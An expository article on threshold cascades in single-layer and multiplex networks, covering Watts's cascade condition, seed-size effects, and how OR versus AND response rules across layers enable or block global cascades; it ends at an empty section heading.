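# Threshold cascades on multiplex and multilayer networks

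## How threshold cascades work, and what a layer is

A threshold cascade is a chain of changes in a network where each member changes state once a large enough share of its neighbours has changed. The members might be people taking up a habit, banks defaulting on their debts or firms switching to a new technology. Most cascades stop close to where they began, but a few spread from a very small start to a large part of the network, and theorists try to explain when that can happen. They first studied networks with only one kind of link, and later those in which the same members have several kinds of link at once, such as people who influence one another both as friends and as colleagues, or banks that both lend to one another and trade derivatives. These networks are called multiplex, and each kind of link forms a layer.

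### The threshold rule

A network consists of nodes and links between pairs of nodes. Two nodes that share a link are neighbours. A node's degree (k) is its number of neighbours, and the mean degree (z) is the average of k over all nodes. Each node is either inactive or active. At the start only a few nodes, the seeds, are active.

The standard model comes from the sociologist Duncan Watts's 2002 paper, *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*. Each node has a threshold R between 0 and 1. It becomes active once at least a fraction R of its neighbours are active, and it then stays active. In the 1970s, Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter had already modelled people who act once enough others have acted. In Granovetter's version everyone reacts to the whole crowd, whereas a node in Watts's model reacts only to its neighbours.

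Because the threshold is a fraction, one active neighbour counts for less the more neighbours a node has. If R = 0.18, a node with five neighbours activates as soon as one of them does, since 1/5 is 0.20, but a node with six needs two active neighbours, since 1/6 is about 0.17. Watts called nodes that a single active neighbour can activate vulnerable, and the rest stable. A node with k neighbours is vulnerable when k is at most 1/R.

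Extra links therefore give a change more routes to travel but make each node harder to tip. If the network has too few links, it splits into small disconnected pieces and a cascade cannot spread far. If it has too many, almost every neighbour of a seed is stable and the cascade stops at its first step. The cascade window is the range of mean degree between these extremes, where global cascades can occur. A global cascade starts from a vanishingly small fraction of a very large network and reaches a non-vanishing fraction of it.

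### The cascade condition

Locating the window comes down to counting how many further activations each activation causes. Imagine a very large random network with a tiny seed, and follow one link outward from a node that has just become active. Well-connected nodes sit at the end of more links, so the node at the far end has degree k with probability kp<sub>k</sub>/z, where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of all nodes that have degree k. Short loops are rare in a sparse random network, so this node almost certainly has no other active neighbour yet. It activates only if it is vulnerable. If it does activate, it has k − 1 other links along which the change can continue. Averaging over all degrees gives the number of further activations per activation, and a cascade can keep growing only if that number exceeds 1:

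$$\sum_{k \le 1/R} \frac{k\,p_k}{z}\,(k-1) > 1$$

Watts derived the same formula differently, as the condition for the vulnerable nodes to form a connected cluster that takes up a finite fraction of the network. Without the restriction to k ≤ 1/R, the sum gives the ordinary condition for the network as a whole to have such a cluster. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026) point out in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* that a network can meet the ordinary condition but fail the stricter one, in which case it is well connected but still immune to small shocks.

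The simplest case is a random network in which every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link. Degrees then follow a Poisson distribution, for which k(k − 1)p<sub>k</sub> equals z²p<sub>k−2</sub>. At R = 0.18 the vulnerable nodes are those with five neighbours or fewer. The sum runs from k = 2 to k = 5 and collapses to

$$z \cdot P(X \le 3) > 1$$

where X is a Poisson variable with mean z. The first factor grows with connectivity and the second shrinks.

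| Mean degree z | P(X ≤ 3) | Further activations per activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.981 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.647 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 0.265 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.151 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.042 | 0.34 |

The product is above 1 between z = 1.02 and z = 5.76, so this range is the window. The product peaks near z = 2.9, where each activation still causes fewer than two more. Raising the threshold narrows the window quickly. Once R exceeds one quarter, only nodes with three neighbours or fewer are vulnerable, the product never rises above 0.84, and global cascades cannot occur on this kind of network at any mean degree.

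Watts checked the prediction by activating a single node in simulated networks of 10,000 nodes, and found a window very close to the calculated one. At the lower edge, nearly every node is vulnerable and only poor connectivity limits cascades, so their sizes follow a power law. Near the upper edge, almost every shock dies at once because it lands among stable nodes, but the rare one that hits the vulnerable cluster spreads to nearly the whole network. A network near this edge can therefore look safe after hundreds of shocks. In 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 nodes with z = 6.14, slightly beyond the edge calculated for an infinite network, Watts saw only one global cascade, and it covered the whole system.

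Stable nodes also activate in a global cascade, even though one active neighbour is not enough to activate them. Once the vulnerable cluster is active, many stable nodes have two or three active neighbours, which is enough to pass their thresholds. This is why the average global cascade in Watts's simulations was about as large as the whole connected part of the network. How often global cascades occurred depended on the size of a smaller group, the vulnerable cluster together with the stable nodes directly next to it.

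All of this assumes that every node has the same threshold. Watts also drew thresholds from a normal distribution and found that the window widened, while a highly skewed distribution of degrees narrowed it. For some threshold distributions the upper edge disappears. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal show that cascades at high connectivity depend on how many nodes have thresholds close to zero. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 0.36, the mean is still 0.18, but by their formula the number of further activations per activation settles near 2.8 as z grows, so adding links never makes the network safe. Having many neighbours therefore protects against cascades only when few nodes have thresholds close to zero, and much of the argument about layers relies on that protection.

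### Cascade size and seed size

The cascade condition gives only the onset of cascades, and only for a vanishingly small seed. To find the final size of a cascade, or to handle seeds of realistic size, researchers usually use a calculation that Gleeson and Cahalane (2007) introduced in *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks*. *Message-Passing Methods for Complex Contagions* (Gleeson and Porter, 2017) explains it step by step.

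The method treats the network as a tree. Pick any node and place it at the top, with its neighbours below it, their other neighbours below them, and so on down, and let activation travel upward. Let q<sub>n</sub> be the probability that a node on level n is active while the node directly above it is still inactive. It can be active because it was a seed, which has probability ρ<sub>0</sub>, the seed fraction. Otherwise enough of the k − 1 nodes below it must be active to make up a fraction R of all k neighbours:

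$$q_n = \rho_0 + (1-\rho_0)\sum_k \frac{k\,p_k}{z}\sum_{m \ge Rk}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}\,q_{n-1}^{\,m}\,(1-q_{n-1})^{k-1-m}$$

The calculation starts with q<sub>0</sub> = ρ<sub>0</sub> and repeats until the value stops changing. One last step then gives the share of the network that ends up active. This step is the same as the others except that the top node has all k of its neighbours below it. If ρ<sub>0</sub> shrinks to zero and only the terms proportional to q are kept, the formula reduces to the cascade condition.

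The method works because it assumes that the node above is inactive. A cruder average lets a node help to activate the neighbour that had activated it. Gleeson and Porter compared both versions with simulations on networks of 100,000 nodes, at R = 0.18 and with one seed per thousand nodes. Only the tree calculation closely matched the simulated sizes.

Seed size matters most near the upper edge. At z = 6 each activation causes only 0.91 further ones, so a cascade from a vanishingly small seed dies out. But most nodes in that network have between six and eleven neighbours, and two active neighbours are enough to activate any of these. A tiny seed almost never gives a node two active neighbours, but a larger one does, and the number of such nodes grows with the square of q. To second order, the formula at z = 6 is q ≈ ρ<sub>0</sub> + 0.91q + 13q². This equation has a small solution, at which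 a cascade can stop, only if ρ<sub>0</sub> is below about 0.00017, or roughly one seed per 6,000 nodes. Above that density, the cascade keeps spreading.

Solving the full formula at R = 0.18 puts the upper edge near z = 6.4 for one seed per thousand nodes and near z = 9.2 for one per hundred. The lower edge hardly moves. Far above the window, a cascade needs many seeds. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) describes a 4,500-node network with z = 11.5, in which only nodes with four neighbours or fewer were vulnerable. It took about 215 seeds, nearly 5% of the network, to set off a cascade in just a fifth or so of the runs. The shift from too few seeds to enough was abrupt. Whether a dense network is safe from cascades therefore depends on the seed size.

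### A ceiling at one half

The window depends on the shape of the network, and other shapes allow cascades at higher thresholds than random networks do. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) studied a game in which each player gains from matching the neighbours' choices and switches once at least a given fraction of them have switched, the same switching rule as Watts's. He took an infinite population in which nobody has more than some fixed number of neighbours, and looked for the highest threshold at which a finite group can convert everyone. That threshold is 1/4 on a square grid with four neighbours each, 3/8 when the four diagonal neighbours are added, and 1/2 on a line, which is the highest possible on any single network.

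Counting the mixed links, those that join an active node to an inactive one, shows why. If R is above one half, any node that activates has more active neighbours than inactive ones, so each activation lowers the number of mixed links by at least one. That number starts no higher than the total number of links the seeds have, so the cascade must stop after at most that many activations. With randomly chosen seeds, the final active share cannot exceed about ρ<sub>0</sub>(1 + z). With one seed per thousand nodes and a mean degree of 4, the active share could reach at most half a percent of the network.

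When the threshold R is exactly one half, it matters whether the rule requires the active fraction of a node's neighbours to be "at least R" or "more than R". In a line, a node with one active neighbour out of two activates only under the "at least R" rule, and activation then spreads along the line indefinitely. Some authors use the stricter rule and accordingly put Morris's bound at R ≥ 1/2. At R = 0.18, the two rules give the same result for any node with fewer than 50 neighbours.

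Cascades can occur at thresholds up to one quarter on Poisson networks and up to one half on a line. Morris attributes the difference to how fast the number of nodes within reach grows with each step. When nodes' neighbours are mostly neighbours of one another, that number grows slowly, and the cascade keeps reaching nodes that already have several active neighbours. In a random network, the number grows exponentially, and the cascade reaches most nodes through one link at a time.

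### Layers, multiplex networks and multilayer networks

So far all links have been interchangeable. *Towards real-world complexity* (Lee, Min and Goh, 2015) defines a multiplex network as one in which more than one type of link connects the same set of nodes, with each type forming a layer. A multiplex network with two layers is called a duplex. A node has a separate degree in each layer. For example, a person might have four close friends and twenty colleagues. Mean degree also refers to a single layer.

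*Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (Battiston, Frasca and colleagues, 2026) uses a more formal description, in which each node has a copy, or replica, in every layer, and replicas can be linked to each other. A traveller changing from train to bus at the same station uses such a link. When the replicas are simply the same thing, as with a person who is both a friend and a colleague, these links are unnecessary, and the network amounts to one set of nodes with links in several colours. Ignoring the colours gives the merged network.

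Multilayer networks are a wider class than multiplex networks. A node may have a different state in each layer, the layers may have different members, and a link may run from a node in one layer to a different node in another, as when a power station supplies a telephone exchange. Lee and colleagues note that many authors also use "multiplex" loosely for this wider class. The difference matters for cascades because a change of state in one layer may not apply in the others. A person who adopts a habit does so among both friends and colleagues, but a firm that fails in one market may survive, weakened, in another.

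Lee and colleagues distinguish how layers connect from how they work together, and stress that the same pattern of connections can behave quite differently depending on how the layers work together. In a threshold cascade, layers work together through the response rule, which sets how a node combines the activity it meets in different layers.

### Three response rules

Under the OR rule, a node activates when the threshold is passed in at least one layer. *Multiplexity-facilitated cascades in networks* (Brummitt, Lee and Goh, 2011) uses this rule and motivates it with the example of a person who adopts a smartphone application because enough colleagues recommend it, regardless of what friends and family do. Under the AND rule, a node activates only when the threshold is passed in every layer in which it has neighbours. For example, someone might join a risky protest only if both workmates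 and family are taking part.

The weighted rule gives each type of link its own weight and compares the weighted fraction of active neighbours, taken over all layers, with a single threshold R. If m<sub>1</sub> of a node's k<sub>1</sub> neighbours in the first layer are active, and m<sub>2</sub> of k<sub>2</sub> in the second, the node activates when (w<sub>1</sub>m<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>m<sub>2</sub>) / (w<sub>1</sub>k<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>k<sub>2</sub>) is at least R. With equal weights, this is Watts's rule on the merged network if no pair of nodes is linked in both layers.

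The rules can give different results for the same node. Suppose a node has a threshold of R = 0.18 and four neighbours in each of two layers. Within one layer, a single active neighbour is 1/4 of the neighbours, which exceeds the threshold. In the merged network it is only 1/8, so the node needs two active neighbours (2/8) to exceed the threshold.

| Active neighbours | OR | Merged, or equal weights | AND |
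|---|---|---|---|
| One, in either layer | activates | stays inactive | stays inactive |
| Two, both in the same layer | activates | activates | stays inactive |
| One in each layer | activates | activates | activates |

If links in the first layer count three times as much as links in the second, one active neighbour in the first layer contributes 3/16, or 0.19, which is enough to activate the node. In the second layer, it takes three active neighbours. The node is therefore vulnerable through the first layer but stable through the second. The same can happen under the OR rule when a node's degree differs between layers. For example, the person with four friends and twenty colleagues needs one active friend or four active colleagues.

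The ranking in the table holds for any node. The weighted total is an average of the active shares in the separate layers, so it lies between the lowest and highest shares. If every layer's share passes the threshold, the average does too, and if the average passes, at least one layer's share must. So with the same links, seeds and thresholds, the OR rule always produces a cascade at least as large as the weighted rule does, and the weighted rule produces one at least as large as the AND rule does.

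Under the merged rule, the single-layer window shows that adding a layer to a network can either enable or prevent global cascades. At R = 0.18, neither of two independent random layers with z = 0.8 can carry a global cascade alone, but the merged network has a mean degree of 1.6 and lies inside the window. If each layer instead has z = 4, both can carry global cascades alone, but the merged network, at z = 8, cannot. Researchers disagree about whether adding another kind of link generally makes large cascades easier or harder, and much of the disagreement depends on whether inactive neighbours in one layer should count against active neighbours in another.

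## The case that extra layers make cascades easier

If one kind of relationship is enough to change someone's mind, every further kind gives that person another way to be persuaded. Brummitt and colleagues calculated this effect and concluded that multiplex networks are "generically more vulnerable to global cascades" than networks with a single kind of link. Their conclusion depends on the OR rule, under which a node activates if it passes its threshold in at least one layer. Layers in which the node has no neighbours have no effect, and inactive neighbours in one layer, such as colleagues, cannot stop a node from activating once enough of its neighbours in another layer, such as friends, have switched.

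The rule alone guarantees that adding a layer never makes a cascade smaller, whatever the shape of the network, if the seeds and thresholds stay the same. Every node that activates with only the first layer in place still reaches its threshold in that layer after a second is added, so it activates again, and other nodes may activate through the second layer. The harder question is whether two layers that each block global cascades can together allow one.

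### The recursion for two layers

To answer it, Brummitt and colleagues extended the tree calculation of *Seed size strongly affects cascades on random networks* to two independent random layers. The one-layer calculation needs only q, the probability that a node is active while the node above it in the tree is still inactive. With two layers, this probability depends on which layer contains the link between them, because the inactive node above counts as a neighbour only in that layer. The calculation therefore uses q<sub>1</sub> for nodes whose upward link is in layer 1 and q<sub>2</sub> for those whose upward link is in layer 2.

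Each layer i can activate a node in two situations. Let a<sub>i</sub> be the probability that it does so when the inactive node above is one of the node's neighbours in layer i, and b<sub>i</sub> the probability when it is not:

$$a_i(q)=\sum_{k\ge 1}\frac{k\,p^{(i)}_k}{z_i}\sum_{m\ge Rk}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}q^m(1-q)^{k-1-m}$$

$$b_i(q)=\sum_{k\ge 1}p^{(i)}_k\sum_{m\ge Rk}^{k}\binom{k}{m}q^m(1-q)^{k-m}$$

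Here p<sub>k</sub><sup>(i)</sup> is the share of nodes with k neighbours in layer i, and z<sub>i</sub> is that layer's mean degree. A node stays inactive only if it is not a seed and neither layer activates it. The layers are independent, so these probabilities multiply, and each round of the calculation replaces the old values with new ones:

$$q_1 \leftarrow 1-(1-\rho_0)\,[1-a_1(q_1)]\,[1-b_2(q_2)]$$

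$$q_2 \leftarrow 1-(1-\rho_0)\,[1-a_2(q_2)]\,[1-b_1(q_1)]$$

Brummitt and colleagues write the same recursion as a single sum over both degrees. Both q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> start at the seed fraction ρ<sub>0</sub> and are updated until they settle. The final active share is then 1 − (1 − ρ<sub>0</sub>)[1 − b<sub>1</sub>(q<sub>1</sub>)][1 − b<sub>2</sub>(q<sub>2</sub>)], since the node at the top of the tree has no parent in either layer. A third layer would add one more factor to each product, and because no factor exceeds 1, it could raise the final active share but not lower it.

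### From the recursion to a matrix

When the seed is vanishingly small, a node almost never has two active neighbours, and only the terms proportional to q<sub>1</sub> and q<sub>2</sub> matter. The recursion then reduces to multiplication by a 2 by 2 matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} q_1\\ q_2\end{pmatrix}\leftarrow\begin{pmatrix} J_{11}&J_{12}\\ J_{21}&J_{22}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} q_1\\ q_2\end{pmatrix}$$

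$$J_{11}=\sum_{k\le 1/R}\frac{k(k-1)\,p^{(1)}_k}{z_1}\qquad J_{12}=\sum_{k\le 1/R}k\,p^{(2)}_k$$

Swapping the layers gives J<sub>22</sub> and J<sub>21</sub>.

Each entry is an average count. J<sub>11</sub>, the quantity in Watts's cascade condition, is the number of further nodes that a node activates through layer 1 after being activated through layer 1 itself. J<sub>12</sub> is the number that the same node activates through layer 2. The node has z<sub>2</sub> layer-2 neighbours on average. Each of them has k layer-2 neighbours with probability kp<sub>k</sub><sup>(2)</sup>/z<sub>2</sub>, and is vulnerable through layer 2 if k is at most 1/R. Multiplying z<sub>2</sub> by the probability that a neighbour is vulnerable gives the sum above. The sum does not contain the factor k − 1 because the node was activated through layer 1, which used none of its layer-2 links.

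The early cascade thus resembles a family tree in which every activation can have offspring of two types. Mathematicians call this a two-type branching process. After a few generations, the number of activations grows or shrinks by the same factor each time, and that factor is the leading eigenvalue λ of the matrix. The cascade condition is λ > 1, where

$$\lambda=\frac{J_{11}+J_{22}}{2}+\sqrt{\left(\frac{J_{11}-J_{22}}{2}\right)^2+J_{12}J_{21}}$$

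λ is never smaller than J<sub>11</sub> or J<sub>22</sub>. Counts cannot be negative, so J<sub>12</sub>J<sub>21</sub> is at least zero and the square root is at least half the difference between J<sub>11</sub> and J<sub>22</sub>. Adding half that difference to their average gives the larger of the two. So if one layer meets its own cascade condition, the pair meets the joint condition, for any degree distributions.

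The inequality is strict when J<sub>12</sub> and J<sub>21</sub> are both positive, which requires some vulnerable nodes in each layer. These two entries matter only through their product, so if activations passed from layer 1 to layer 2 but never back, the second layer would not help start a global cascade.

### Layers that block cascades alone

For random layers with Poisson degrees and R = 0.18, J<sub>11</sub> is z<sub>1</sub> times the probability that a Poisson variable with mean z<sub>1</sub> is at most 3. J<sub>21</sub> is z<sub>1</sub> times the probability that the same variable is at most 4. Global cascades can occur on a single layer only if its mean degree is between 1.02 and 5.76, so they cannot occur on any layer in this table alone.

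| Mean degrees of layers 1 and 2 | J<sub>11</sub> | J<sub>22</sub> | J<sub>12</sub> | J<sub>21</sub> | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.59 |
| 7 and 7 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.78 |
| 8 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 9 and 9 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 |

The first row is expected, since two sparse layers together have enough links to connect the network. The third row is more surprising. The layer with z = 8 is too dense to carry a global cascade alone, and the layer with z = 0.5 is too sparse, but the two together can carry one.

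The sparse layer makes cascades easier because, through it, a single active neighbour can activate well-connected nodes that would need two or more active neighbours in the dense layer. One dense-layer neighbour can activate a node only if that node has at most five neighbours in the layer, where the average is eight. About one in ten of the nodes at the end of a dense-layer link meet this condition. A node activated this way has on average only 3.4 dense-layer neighbours besides the one that activated it, so it activates about 0.34 more nodes in that layer. A node activated through the sparse layer can have any number of dense-layer neighbours, with an average of eight, so it activates about 0.80 nodes there.

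One dense-layer activation directly causes, on average, 0.34 more in the dense layer and 0.50 in the sparse layer. Each of these sparse-layer activations starts a run that dies out after about two activations in that layer, including the first. Each node in the run activates 0.80 others in the dense layer. In total, one dense-layer activation leads to slightly more than 1.1 new ones in that layer, so the cascade keeps going.

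The margin is small, so by the same branching calculation a single random seed sets off a global cascade only about one time in eight. Otherwise, the spread dies out early. A cascade that survives reaches almost every node, because as more nodes become active, most of the others soon have a second active neighbour.

Adding a sparse layer with mean degree z = 0.5 raises the upper edge of the dense layer's cascade window from 5.76 to about 8.3. A layer with z = 0.9, which is still too sparse to carry a cascade alone, raises it to about 11.5. When both layers have the same mean degree, the window runs from 0.50 to 8.26 per layer. The window does eventually close, as the last row of the table shows.

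### Simulations and the limits of the matrix condition

Brummitt and colleagues simulated cascades on duplexes of 100,000 nodes with a seed fraction of 0.001. They gave both layers the same mean degree and varied that degree and the threshold, R. The edge of the region where large cascades appeared nearly matched the boundary λ = 1. At R = 0.18 they also tried seed fractions from 0.0005 to 0.005, and the full recursion matched the simulated cascade sizes. As mean degree increases, cascade size grows continuously from the lower edge of the cascade window and drops abruptly at the upper edge, as it does with one layer.

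The matrix condition differs from the simulations because it ignores nodes that activate only after two or more neighbours have. For layers of equal mean degree at R = 0.18, the condition puts the upper edge at 8.26, but solving the recursion with one seed per thousand nodes puts it near 9.2. So the condition is sufficient for global cascades, but not necessary when seeds are of realistic size.

Lee, Brummitt and Goh (2014), in *Threshold cascades with response heterogeneity in multiplex networks*, located the boundaries of the cascade region with a method that includes these later activations. They counted how many rounds the recursion needs before successive values differ by less than 10<sup>−10</sup>. The recursion settles most slowly at the boundaries, so the count peaks there. When every node followed the OR rule, the cascade region of the duplex was still larger than that of a single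 layer.

Brummitt and colleagues found that the cascade region grew similarly when the layers had unequal mean degrees and when they had very broad degree distributions, in which a few nodes have far more links than the rest. It also grew when they split the links of a single merged network at random into two layers. These results confirm the mathematics on artificial networks but give no evidence on whether people or banks follow the OR rule.

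### Thresholds above one half

Global cascades are impossible on a single Poisson network once R exceeds one quarter, but with two such layers they remain possible up to one half. For R between one third and one half, a node is vulnerable through a layer only if it has one or two neighbours in that layer, and λ equals z(2 + z)e<sup>−z</sup>. λ peaks at 1.17 when z is about 1.4.

Above one half, a single active neighbour can activate a node only if it is the node's sole neighbour in that layer. The diagonal entries of the matrix then fall to zero. A node that activates through its only link in a layer has no other link there along which to pass the change, so the cascade must switch layers at every step. With n layers, the node has n − 1 others to use. In each it has z neighbours on average, and each of these has no other neighbour in that layer with probability e<sup>−z</sup>. The cascade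 condition becomes

$$(n-1)\,z\,e^{-z}>1$$

The product ze<sup>−z</sup> is largest at z = 1, where it equals 1/e, or about 0.37. Three layers give at most 0.74 and four give at most 1.10, so global cascades first become possible with four layers. With four layers, they are possible from z = 0.62 to z = 1.51, and with ten layers, from about 0.13 to 3.4.

The condition does not depend on the threshold R, so it is the same at R = 0.6 as at R = 1, where a node activates only once all its neighbours in some layer are active. Solving the recursion at R = 1 for four layers with z = 1 gives a final cascade of about 95% of the network.

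The number four depends on Poisson degrees. For other distributions, the share of nodes with exactly one neighbour in a layer replaces ze<sup>−z</sup>. *Cascades on Networks with Functional Structure* (Kluge and Kuehn, 2025) derives a similar condition for directed links. If everyone has exactly one neighbour in each layer, three layers are enough. Suppose each person has one flatmate, one business partner and one training partner, and adopts a habit once everyone else in any one of these groups has adopted it. Each group contains only one other person, so that person's adoption is enough, and the habit passes along every link.

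This does not contradict the ceiling of one half that Morris proved for single networks. His proof requires every activation to reduce the number of links between active and inactive nodes, which is guaranteed only if each node needs a majority of all its neighbours to be active before it switches.

Under the OR rule, R is a share of one layer's neighbours. A node with one neighbour in each of four layers activates when one of them, a quarter of its neighbours, is active. Its activation removes one mixed link in the layer that activated it and can create one in each of the other three. Morris's bound still holds for each layer alone and for the merged network under a single threshold, but it does not cover a rule that lets a minority of a node's neighbours across all layers activate it.

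Brummitt and colleagues suggest that even people who are hard to persuade might all buy a new device if they take part a little in many social spheres. The mathematics supports this, but the result depends on people who have exactly one contact in some sphere. At z = 1, 37% of people have exactly one contact in any given sphere, and the model treats that contact's choice as the unanimous opinion of the sphere. Someone who would adopt only after nine out of ten colleagues had, but who would copy the only person they know at a sports club, is not hard to persuade in the ordinary sense. If a lone contact carries less weight than a full group, the result weakens or disappears.

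### Prediction and control

Brummitt and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably predict cascades without knowing all the layers. Someone who observed only the dense layer in the example above would calculate 0.34 further activations per activation and judge the network safe, but the true figure under the OR rule is 1.06. Adding the sparse links without recording which layer each link belongs to would lower the estimate to 0.26.

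Brummitt and colleagues propose controlling cascades by adding or removing a sparse layer, which they expect to be easier than altering an existing dense network. In a duplex of 100,000 nodes with mean degrees of 8 and 0.5, the dense layer has 400,000 links and the sparse layer 25,000. Removing the sparse layer eliminates about 6% of all links and returns the network to 0.34. The remaining dense layer can withstand one seed per thousand nodes, but not one per hundred.

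Removing only about 2,300 sparse links would bring λ down to 1, but this would protect the network only against the smallest seeds. Someone who wants a cascade, such as an advertiser, would instead add a sparse layer. Brummitt and colleagues suggest that each new medium may make advertising more effective, and each new way of lending may make banks more vulnerable.

### What the argument assumes

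The figures for layers that produce a cascade only when combined assume that the layers are independent, meaning that a node's degree in one layer is unrelated to its degree in the other and the same two nodes are almost never linked in both. Lee, Brummitt and Goh list correlated degrees and overlapping links among the features of real networks that their model leaves out. Overlap can remove the gain entirely. If the second layer is an exact copy of the first, every node has the same share of active neighbors in both, so the cascade is the same as with one layer.

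Independence between layers also helps justify the branching calculation. Kluge and Kuehn point out that its standard theorems require that activations in any layer can eventually lead to activations in every other layer. Independent layers that contain vulnerable nodes meet this requirement, but layers that depend on one another may not.

The calculation also assumes that each layer is tree-like, with few short loops. Brummitt and colleagues checked that the loops created by combining two large, sparse random layers are too rare to matter. But friendship networks contain many short loops within a single layer, because people's friends often know one another. Hackett, Melnik and Gleeson found in *Cascades on a class of clustered random networks* (2010) that such clustering can increase or decrease the expected cascade size, and they derived a criterion for which occurs. So clustering could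 shift the edges of the window in either direction.

None of this affects the simpler result that adding a layer never shrinks a cascade. That result requires only the OR rule and thresholds that stay the same when the layer is added. Constant thresholds are a strong assumption. At R = 0.18, each activation in a single layer with z = 5 leads to 1.33 further activations, and adding a second layer like it raises the figure to 3.53. If adding the second layer also raised the threshold in both layers to 0.26, the figure would fall to 0.83 and global cascades would stop.

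Such a rise is plausible in some settings. A person with a second circle of friends might want more agreement within each circle before acting, and a bank with a second line of business might use its profits there to cover losses in the first. The OR rule excludes both possibilities. Battiston and colleagues are more cautious than the original paper, writing that several layers "can facilitate" cascades that would not occur in the layers separately.

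## The case that extra layers can block cascades

The case for easier cascades assumed that every node follows the OR rule. Lee, Brummitt and Goh, who had also made that case, later let a share ε of the nodes follow the OR rule and the rest the AND rule. The second layer then helped or hindered cascades depending on ε.

They apply the two rules to banks as well as people. An OR bank defaults when enough of its borrowers of any one type have defaulted, while an AND bank defaults only when enough of its borrowers of every type have.

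Under the AND rule, any single layer can prevent a node from activating, however little that layer matters. This is more plausible for people than for banks. A bank that followed the rule would survive the default of all its mortgage borrowers as long as its business borrowers kept paying. Among people, lone contacts again cause difficulty, this time by preventing action: someone who knows only one person at a sports club cannot act until that person does, even if every friend and colleague already has.

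### Why the AND rule nearly abolishes cascades

Suppose first that all nodes follow the AND rule, in two independent Poisson layers with a tiny seed. A node with one active neighbour in layer 1 almost never has another active neighbour anywhere. If it has any neighbours in layer 2, they are all inactive, so it stays inactive too. It can activate only if it has no layer-2 links at all, which has probability e<sup>−z</sup>, and no more than 1/R neighbours in layer 1. A node that activates this way has no layer-2 links along which to pass the change. The entries J<sub>12</sub> and J<sub>21</sub> of the cascade matrix are therefore zero, and the layers cannot help each other. For equal layers at R = 0.18, the eigenvalue is

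$$\lambda = z\,e^{-z}\,P(X\le 3)$$

where X is again a Poisson variable with mean z. The product ze<sup>−z</sup> never exceeds 1/e, or 0.37, so λ peaks at 0.36. Lowering the threshold does not help, because it can only bring the last factor closer to 1.

If the layers have different mean degrees, the figure for layer 1 is its single-layer value multiplied by e<sup>−z₂</sup>. The single-layer value at R = 0.18 is never above 1.94, so a second layer with a mean degree of 0.67, in which about half the nodes have no links, is enough to rule out global cascades on any Poisson layer. Adding a sparse layer therefore prevents cascades among AND nodes, whereas Brummitt and colleagues proposed removing one to prevent them.

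The OR rule guaranteed that an extra layer never shrinks a cascade, and the AND rule gives a similar guarantee in the other direction. If the seeds and thresholds stay the same, adding a second layer never activates a node that has first-layer links and would otherwise have stayed inactive. Such a node still needs enough active neighbours in the first layer, and the second layer can now also keep it inactive. A second layer may, however, activate nodes with no first-layer links. If the second layer is an exact copy of the first, the cascade stays the same.

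Larger seeds can still trigger a cascade, because some nodes then start with active neighbours in both layers. Solving the full recursion for AND nodes at R = 0.18 shows that the seed must contain about 4.8% of the network even at the most favourable density, near z = 3.5. A single layer of that density needs only a vanishingly small seed.

Low thresholds do not remove the need for seeds. Baxter, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2013), in *Weak percolation on multiplex networks*, studied the weakest possible version of the rule, in which one active neighbour in each layer is enough. They also required every node to have such a neighbour in every layer, so a node with no links in one layer never activates unless it is a seed. For two equal Poisson layers their equations reduce to

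$$q=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0)\,(1-e^{-zq})^2$$

For small q, the last term is about z²q², so nothing spreads from a vanishingly small seed. At z = 5, a large cascade requires a seed of about 1.1%. *A unified approach to percolation processes on multiplex networks* (2016) reports that two layers are enough to make the active share jump under this rule.

Without seeds, the same equation describes mutual percolation (reviewed by Lee and colleagues in 2015), in which a node works only while it belongs to a large connected group in every layer. The equation always has the solution q = 0, but when z is at least 2.46, it also has a solution with at least 51% of nodes working. In that range, a network settles at the higher solution if all its nodes start out working and stays at zero if none do.

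In mutual percolation, a node keeps working only if it keeps its place in every layer (an AND rule), so it fails once it loses its place in any one layer (an OR rule). Requiring support from every layer makes it hard for adoption to start, but makes it easier for a working network to collapse.

### Mixing the two rules

Most populations presumably contain both kinds of node. With two equal layers, the recursion needs only one probability, q. As before, a(q) is the chance that a node has enough active neighbours in the layer containing its link to the inactive node above, and b(q) is the chance that it has enough in the other layer. An OR node needs either, while an AND node needs the first and must also have either enough active neighbours in the other layer or no neighbours there:

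$$q\leftarrow\rho_0+(1-\rho_0)\Big\{\varepsilon\,[1-(1-a)(1-b)]+(1-\varepsilon)\,a\,(e^{-z}+b)\Big\}$$

For small q at R = 0.18, a is about zP(X ≤ 3)q and b is about zP(X ≤ 4)q. Keeping only the terms proportional to q gives the eigenvalue for the mixture:

$$\lambda=z\Big\{P(X\le 3)\,[\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)e^{-z}]+\varepsilon\,P(X\le 4)\Big\}$$

| Share of OR nodes | Largest λ at any z | Cascade window, vanishingly small seed |
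|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.43 | 0.50 to 8.26 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 0.83 to 6.72 |
| 30% | 1.38 | 1.31 to 5.23 |
| 20% | 0.96 | none |
| 10% | 0.57 | none |
| 0% | 0.36 | none |
| Single layer | 1.94 | 1.02 to 5.76 |

Lee, Brummitt and Goh mapped the combinations of mean degree and threshold at which one seed per thousand nodes sets off large cascades. With less than about 30% OR nodes, this region was smaller than for a single layer. For vanishingly small seeds at R = 0.18, the eigenvalue gives a slightly higher figure, about 35%. Below that share, the range of mean degrees that allows large cascades starts higher and ends lower than for a single layer. Between about 35% and 39%, the range still starts higher but no longer ends lower.

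A second layer blocks cascades only when most nodes follow the AND rule, and even a minority of OR nodes can cancel the effect. A duplex with 40% OR nodes and 60% AND nodes still has a wider cascade window than either of its layers alone.

### Why the onset can be sudden

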